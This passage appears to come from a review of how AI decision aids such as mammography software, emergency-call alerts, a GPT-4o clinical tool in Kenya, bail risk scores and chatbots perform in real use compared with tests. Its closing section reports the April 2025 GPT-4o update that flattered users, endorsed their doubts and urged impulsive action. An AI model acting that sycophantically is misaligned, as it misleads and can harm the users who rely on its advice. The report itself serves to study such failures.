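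Reweighting also assumes that each group's effect stays the same when the mix changes. That is reasonable for novices and experts who work separately, but not for rare diseases, because a radiologist reads a scan differently when cancer is rare. If researchers measure the program's effect on cancerous and healthy scans in a set with 50 per cent cancers, they can't calculate its effect in the clinic by weighting the two results by their shares there. The assumption also fails if Raji and Liu's models are right, because a judge's response to one score then depends on how many other scores she sees.

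A formula also cannot supply the effect of a condition that no participant experienced. If nobody in the experiment faced a waiting room or a possible lawsuit, the data contain no information about the effects of those conditions. The data in the example are equally consistent with these conditions halving the program's effect on experts and with their doubling it. The field effect would be 6 points instead of 8 in the first case, and 12 in the second.

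Researchers can address this by adding the missing condition to the experiment, for instance by interrupting half the participants or by making some of them defend their decisions to a senior colleague. The laboratory version will be milder than the condition at work, so the experiment may not show the right size of effect. Egami and Hartman therefore separate generalising the size of an effect from generalising its direction, which requires weaker assumptions. If a program improves decisions for novices and experts, with and without interruptions, and whether targets are common or rare, a hospital has some reason to expect an improvement on its own wards, even if it can't say how large.

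## What happened when systems that did well in tests entered clinics and courts?

Breast screening has the longest record of how laboratory results carry over to ordinary work. Since 1998, companies have sold software to help radiologists read mammograms. Radiologists read millions of them, and doctors usually learn within a year or two which women had cancer.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

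*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared the performance of nine experienced radiologists in the clinic and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, they reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there.

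Evans and colleagues, described earlier, found instead that radiologists missed more cancers in normal work than in a laboratory session. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Screening Mammography* why such studies disagree. In earlier studies where radiologists did better in the clinic, they had extra images or a program's markings there that they did not have in the laboratory.

Soh and colleagues tried to remove that difference. Ten expert readers each reread about 200 mammograms they had originally read in their clinical work. On a scale from 0 to 1, their test readings agreed with their original readings at 0.72 to 0.73 when they could also see the woman's previous mammograms, and at 0.69 when they couldn't. Five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, and their two readings agreed at only 0.77. So the change from clinic to test added little to readers' usual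 inconsistency.

The readers tended to score somewhat higher in the tests than in the clinic, but this may be because of how Soh and colleagues built the sets. Each set was meant to hold ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten she had missed, which fixed her clinical score at about half. Anyone who rereads such a set will probably do better, because some of the original misses were bad luck.

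### Computer-aided detection

The first programs for reading mammograms, known as computer-aided detection or CAD, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998.

The main evidence for computer-aided detection came from old mammograms. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) collected mammograms of women who were later found to have cancer. Radiologists who reviewed the films judged that 115 of the women should have been called back for more tests at the time. The program marked the cancer in 89 of those 115 cases, or 77 per cent.

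A laboratory test from 2003 measured how much such marks helped radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 women's cases with and without a program. Thirty-one of the women had a cancer that doctors had found only after a screening mammogram had been read as clear. The radiologists identified 32.2 per cent of these cancers without the program and 42.1 per cent with it. But they also recalled more of the healthy women, 16.9 per cent without the program and 23.9 per cent with it.

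The program looks worth having in that set of cases, but less so in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer. About a quarter of the women in the set had cancer, and the program led the average radiologist to find three more cancers and recall six more healthy women, or two unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. In ordinary screening, about 5.5 women in 1,000 have cancer. If the same percentages held there, the program would add about half a cancer and 69 unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women, or nearly 130 recalls for each extra cancer found. Even this estimate probably overstates the benefit, since radiologists had already missed the cancers in the test set once and most cancers in screening are easier to see.

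*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, radiologists at those seven facilities correctly cleared 90.2 per cent of women without cancer before the change and 87.2 per cent after it, which amounts to 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 such women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by 19.7 per cent, while the rate at which radiologists found cancer did not change.

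The seven facilities were a small sample, and their radiologists were still getting used to the software. Other researchers also reached more favorable conclusions. In a study led by the radiologist Gromet, described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. In England, where two people read each mammogram, the trial in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* tested whether one reader with CAD could replace the pair. Among 31,057 women, the single reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers did, with slightly more recalls.

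The largest study found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared about 496,000 American mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without. They correctly cleared 91.6 per cent of healthy women with it and 91.4 per cent without. The only difference listed in The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* is that radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, which is abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have caused harm.

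Neither American study assigned CAD at random, so facilities that bought it may have differed from those that did not. But *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2015) reports on 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and a benefit as large as the one in the 2003 experiment would have been hard to miss in a group that size.

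The 2003 experiment also suggests what went wrong. The program made 340 marks on the 120 cases, nearly three per woman, and marked 82 per cent of the women who did not have cancer. A radiologist who believes such marks will recall too many women, as seems to have happened in Fenton and colleagues' study. If she learns to ignore them, she will perform much as she would have without the program, as in Lehman and colleagues' study. Radiologists may move from the first response to the second as they gain experience, but nobody followed the same radiologists to find out.

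### The Swedish MASAI trial

Newer software has done better. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the normal practice there, or with the help of Transpara 1.7, a program trained to recognise cancer using large numbers of past mammograms. The program scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

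In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI program and 5.0 without it. False alarms hardly changed, and the radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do with the program (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*).

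As with thyroid cancer, finding more tumours isn't necessarily a benefit. A better measure is the number of women diagnosed with cancer within two years of a clear mammogram, because it counts the cancers that screening missed. In 2026, the MASAI researchers reported 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of showing that the program was not appreciably worse than a second radiologist, but did not show that it was better.

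Two things changed between CAD and the MASAI trial, and the trial can't separate their effects. The software became more accurate, so a mark or a high score was more likely to indicate cancer. The Swedish clinics also used the software to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram, which works whether or not the radiologists pay attention to the marks. The trial tested one program in one Swedish region, with experienced radiologists, so a clinic that adds the same program to a different routine may get a different result.

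### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

An emergency dispatcher has about a minute to recognise from a frightened caller's description that someone's heart has stopped, so that she can tell the caller to start chest compressions. Researchers in Copenhagen tested software that listens to these calls.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues first tested software for recognising cardiac arrest on recordings of about 108,000 past emergency calls, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, 2019). The software recognised 84 per cent of the arrests, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls had recognised 73 per cent.

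Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the software on live calls, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. It analysed 169,049 calls in 2018 and 2019 and classified 5,242 as suspected arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert in a random half of these suspected cases. Doctors later confirmed 654 arrests across both halves. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 with the alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

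The software again caught more arrests than dispatchers without alerts did, 85.0 per cent compared with 77.5. But dispatchers recognised most of those arrests anyway. In the group without alerts, they missed only 32 of the arrests that the software had flagged, so alerts could have helped them recognise at most 32 more. The comparison on recordings could not show this overlap because it counted the arrests each side caught, but not those that only the software caught.

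False alarms may have weakened the alerts as well, since only one in eight concerned a confirmed arrest.

The alerts could still have helped, despite the trial's result. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points worse to about 7 better. At the upper end, the alerts would have helped dispatchers recognise roughly 7 of the 9.5 arrests per hundred that they were missing.

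### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that general practitioners do elsewhere. In early 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the officer the model's comments. Researchers have since studied models' answers to written cases, the tool's use in the clinics and its effect on patients.

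#### Written cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written from their own work. Five models from 2025 and a group of Kenyan doctors answered the cases as if advising a nurse. Six family physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from doctors and which from models.

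The doctors averaged 2.86 for following medical guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors did worst at including all the critical information, where they scored 2.58 and the models scored 4.16 to 4.68. The panel also judged the models' answers less likely to cause harm.

The gap is large, but the comparison slightly favours the models. The doctors wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, spending about 10 to 15 minutes on each, and more than half of them had under a year's experience. The rating scheme penalised omissions, which favours thorough, typed answers. The researchers ran the models in July and August 2025, after the clinics' trial had finished enrolling patients, and did not include GPT-4o. The test is therefore evidence of what models of that period could do on Kenyan cases, not a forecast that the trial later checked.

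#### What officers did with the advice

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked at ordinary use between July and September 2024. Officers then had to click a button to get advice, and did so in 46.8 per cent of 78,366 consultations. Use rose over the three months, but in September it still ranged from about 41 per cent at one clinic to 81 per cent at another.

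Doctors reviewed the advice from 1,469 of the consultations in which officers had asked for the fullest kind, and judged that it agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases. Mistakes often involved local usage or conditions. For example, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the officer had meant "fair general condition", and it flagged a blood oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

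After reading the advice, the officer changed nothing in the notes in 62 per cent of the reviewed consultations, made minor changes in 24 per cent and made major changes in 13 per cent. If the sample is typical of all use, the tool prompted a major change in about 6 per cent of all consultations (0.468 × 0.13), although nearly all of its advice was sound.

More worryingly, Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, and in 67 of them (58 per cent) it appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes. Where the officer's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led the officer to remove or reduce it in only about 22 per cent of cases.

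The two percentages are not quite comparable. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but must change her plan to adopt a correction. Doctor A's agreement rate had the same flaw. The 58 per cent therefore probably overstates how often the model led officers into error. The model may still have done harm by reassuring them, but nobody can say how much without a group of similar consultations in which officers had no advice.

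#### The trial

For the randomised trial, Penda changed the tool so that officers no longer had to ask. The new version, which ran on a 2025 model of GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing whether each patient's officer had the tool.

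Reviewers examined 1,000 of the red signals and rated 91.8 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The reviewers judged the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases, so they did not attribute the low rate of full adherence to officers sensibly picking out the good parts.

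Even so, the tool seems to have changed what officers wrote. In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, cited by Agweyu and colleagues, also linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the better notes might partly reflect copied text rather than better decisions. The trial found no significant change in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

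The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

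#### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw rates are slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted ratio is better. The most likely reason is that the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The researchers randomised officers, and about six per clinic are too few to balance the groups reliably. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the group with the tool and 9 per cent of those in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2 and 13 per cent respectively.

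An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most patients seen with the tool were at the clinic where failures are common anyway. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within each clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures can't dominate the result.

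In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But these 14 results are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of the others.

#### No significant difference is not no difference

The confidence interval is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Since the tool costs 4 cents per patient to run, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 might well be worth having.

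The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 per cent to 1. That was ambitious, since most of these patients had infections or fevers, and only 2 per cent of those without the tool met the definition of failure. If the tool really does lower the odds of failure to 0.77 times their usual level, a trial of this size would have only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have required roughly 30,000 to 40,000 patients.

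Several features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could talk about their cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to it. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so the tool had less to improve than it would in many clinics. The two-week follow-up was also too short to show the benefit of catching diabetes early, or any gradual loss of the officers' own skills.

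The trial does provide good evidence against a very large effect, which someone might have expected after seeing models outscore doctors by nearly two points out of five.

### Risk scores and judges

American courts have used risk scores for longer than clinics have used language models, but most of the evidence about the scores is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence on how well the scores predict, whether they predict better than judges, and what happens when judges receive them.

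The scores predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores, including the Public Safety Assessment from the Dane County study. Their results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The most impressive result came from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a more advanced program on past bail decisions and calculated what would have happened if the program had made the decisions instead of judges. It could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. These figures assume that the program makes the decisions, so they don't measure how judges would use its predictions.

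Experiments with people suggested a smaller effect. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. Unlike the simulation, these experiments pointed towards what courts later found.

In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail but then returned to their old habits. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and more defendants missed court dates or committed new crimes. After allowing for different trends in different parts of the state, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

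Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report similar findings from Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied scores used in sentencing that were meant to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Judges often overruled the scores, whose influence shrank over the years. Judges' departures from the advice were linked to longer sentences for Black defendants. According to a rough simulation, if judges had always followed the advice, they would have sent fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

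Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower after courts adopted a score. They call the reduction small, but it would matter a good deal if it were real. A court that had been locking up 40 of every 100 defendants would lock up about 30. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court may change its bail rules in the same year it introduces a score, and the score's estimated effect in a before-and-after comparison would then include the effect of the new rules. The one randomised trial, in Dane County, found no significant difference in judges' errors.

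Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had "at most modest effects" on these decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion is well supported for the scores that American courts have used so far, most of which are simple points systems. The second is less secure, because frequent overruling shows only that judges don't follow scores blindly. They may still follow them in the wrong cases.

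Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm, and some of them did better than it did. Those judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or fail to appear.

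### Which link gave way

In each of these cases, the system proved at least somewhat useful at the task on which researchers had tested it, and the losses came in the steps that followed that task.

| System | Where the effect was lost |
|---|---|
| Early CAD | Uptake: correct marks were rare among false ones, so radiologists either believed too many or ignored them |
| Cardiac arrest alerts | Decision: dispatchers had already recognised most of the arrests that the software flagged |
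| AI Consult, 2024 | Exposure and uptake: officers asked for advice in under half of consultations and usually changed nothing |
| AI Consult, 2025 | Outcome: the notes improved, but the trial was too small to tell whether patients did |
| Risk scores | Uptake: judges often overruled the scores, and more so as time passed |

The explanation has the strongest support for the dispatchers, because the trial recorded what they did with and without an alert in the same kind of call. It is least certain for CAD, because neither American study recorded what radiologists did with individual marks.

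A list like this probably makes the gap between tests and practice look wider than it usually is. A system that does well in tests and then disappoints is more newsworthy than one that performs as expected. The trade publication AuntMinnie, for example, reported the dispute over Fenton and colleagues' results under the headline *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Researchers are also more likely to study a system in the field when they already doubt it. But publication can also favour success, because a company has little reason to announce that its product failed in a hospital. The net bias is therefore hard to estimate.

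Some of the gap between test scores and performance in use would occur even if every test were fair. Suppose a hospital tests ten equally good programs and buys the one with the highest score. Part of that program's lead probably comes from luck with the test cases, so its score will tend to fall when the cases change. A second test on fresh cases before installation would remove most of this part of the gap.

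## What do short tests miss about long use?

A second test on fresh cases would still measure only how the program influences the hospital's radiologists in their first days with it. That influence can change over the years they may go on using it. Some will learn which scans it gets wrong and overrule it on those. Others will start accepting its answers without checking, or tire of its false alarms and stop looking at what it flags. A radiologist who rarely reads scans unaided may also get worse at it, and her colleagues may not notice until the program breaks down.

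### Effects at first use, after long use and after withdrawal

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changed as they used a system repeatedly. They define four effects that a trial should estimate separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital compares four groups of radiologists in the tenth week of a trial.

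| Weeks 1 to 9 | Week 10 | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the program | Without | 70% |
| Without the program | With | 80% |
| With the program | With | 76% |
| With the program | Without | 64% |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

immediate effect (first use) = 80 − 70 = +10 points

habituation effect (long use compared with first use) = 76 − 80 = −4 points

global effect (long use compared with no use) = 76 − 70 = +6 points

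skilling effect (withdrawal compared with no use) = 64 − 70 = −6 points

The global effect, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, is what the hospital gets by week 10 if it gives everyone the program. A negative skilling effect is usually called deskilling. A positive one would mean that the radiologists had learned something lasting from working with the program.

A single-session experiment mostly measures the immediate effect, because the participants are new to the system. In this example, it would show a gain of 10 points when the hospital would get 6, and it would not detect the 6-point loss when the program is unavailable. If the session is long, its average also includes some early habituation.

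The result is harder to interpret when participants already use similar systems. Nearly all the Marburg students had used language models before, so the researchers were mostly comparing experienced users with a chatbot to experienced users without one. In the radiology example, that comparison gives 76 − 64 = 12 points, twice the global effect. The Marburg students may not have lost any skill, but the experiment could not have detected a loss.

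When a trial switches a system on and off from case to case, every participant also builds up a history of use. In Raji and Liu's simulation of judges, this history distorted the results. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the usual estimate from such a trial is biased whenever each additional use steadily improves or worsens a person's decisions.

As an alternative, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people have the system throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. This puts people in all four rows of the table in the same week. But a trial with ten periods has 20 schedules, so it needs at least 20 participants, and many more for precise estimates. If a hospital has few radiologists and cares only about the global effect, it would do better to give the program to a random half of them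 for the whole trial.

Comparing all four groups in the same week also separates habituation from other changes. Suppose radiologists who get the program in week 1 gain 14 points from it that week and 6 points in week 10, while those who first get it in week 10 gain 10 points. The new users have not had time to become habituated, so 4 points of the 8-point fall have another cause, such as a change in the patients, and habituation accounts for the other 4.

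A program's benefit can shrink because people accept everything it suggests or because they ignore it, and researchers can't tell which from the size of the habituation effect. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. Researchers could also count how often people follow right and wrong advice, as in the example of the two doctors.

### Do doctors learn from outcomes?

People can learn when to distrust a system only if they see how its advice turns out and draw the right conclusion. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an imaginary disease. The screen labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, and the instructions said an AI had classified them. The physician decided whether to give each patient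 the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were wrong, since the drug had the same effect on both groups. It helped them equally in the first experiment and had no effect on either in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
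| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other, and as a result, about five fewer patients recovered. In the second, the physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and rated it moderately effective.

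The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, although the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 points in the first and not at all in the second. Since 70 per cent of treated patients recovered in both, many physicians may have judged the drug only by the patients who took it. In the second experiment, the average physician saw about 25 untreated patients, and about 18 of them recovered.

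The evidence against the labels was weaker. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, recovery rates would often differ by about 14 points by chance. A physician with good reason to trust the AI could reasonably have kept some trust in its labels, so by Hullman and colleagues' standard, believing in the useless drug was the clearer mistake.

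Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training seems to give little protection in this task. But the task was artificial, because the physicians knew only each patient's label and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. In a clinic, doctors have more information that might expose a wrong label, but they get feedback more slowly and may never hear how a patient got on, so learning from outcomes could be harder than in this experiment.

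### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced ENDO-AID, a program that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed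 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out both sets.

When working without the AI program, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to the program's prompts become less attentive without them.

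The drop is a fair estimate of the program's effect on doctors' skill only if the detection rate would otherwise have stayed at 28.4 per cent, and the study had no centres without AI for comparison. The number of examinations also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent examining the bowel.

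The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. In the months after the program arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients even when it was switched on. That is lower than the rate before it arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, programs of this kind had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. So either the doctors had lost so much skill that the program could not make up for it, or fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

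The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, a drop that chance could easily explain. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

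If the loss of skill is real, it affects how to read other trials. After doctors began using the program, the rate was 25.3 per cent with it and 22.4 per cent without it. A trial that compared assisted and unassisted examinations by doctors already used to AI would report this 2.9-point difference as a gain, even though the assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the unassisted rate before the program was introduced.

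In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without the AI. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors did anything else better.

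In reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, takes that study's results as reassuring. But the Okumura study was also observational, and it came from a single centre. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but far from established.

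### Days and weeks with a chatbot

Longer randomised trials of chatbots have mostly measured feelings and attitudes instead of decisions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers and relationships. The participants later reported following its advice.

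That is evidence that people followed the advice, but not necessarily that it influenced them. A woman who was already planning to ring her brother can truthfully say that she followed a chatbot's advice to ring him. Her saying so also doesn't show that the call made her better off.

People can think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a real donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Giving to charity is only one kind of decision, and people may be more open to advice about their own problems.

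Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 992 people through five days of 15- to 20-minute chatbot conversations about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about them. After each session, the participants rated how willing they were to accept and act on the advice.

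On the first day, people using either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people using the ordinary one. Researchers running a one-day study would have concluded that personalisation puts people off. But willingness rose in all three groups over the week, and fastest in the group with questionnaire profiles, which had closed about half of its gap with the ordinary chatbot's group by the fifth day. Participants also felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent, whether or not it was personalised. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show how much of these changes came from answering the same questions every day.

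*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes as loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

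At first, the voice chatbots seemed better than the text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had.

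This last finding doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because every group had one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. People scored about 2.5 percentage points higher on the mood scale after talking to a version that sought a relationship than after talking to one that avoided it. This boost faded over repeated sessions, which a single-session test would have missed, and the relationship-seeking version did not improve long-term wellbeing.

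### When the system changes too

Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume that the system stays the same throughout the trial, but chatbots often change. A chatbot with a memory may answer the same question differently once it has stored facts about the user. In a long conversation, each reply also depends on the earlier messages. The company may also replace the model without the user noticing. If the company trains new versions on users' ratings, the advice will shift towards what people like to hear.

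A chatbot's memory may also affect how readily people accept suggestions. After the fifth session, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants an unrelated task in which an AI suggested new uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had remembered their conversations accepted more of the plausible suggestions than people with the ordinary chatbot, but no more of the impossible ones. The finding about plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis and could be a fluke.

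### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest example of an update that changed a chatbot's advice. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

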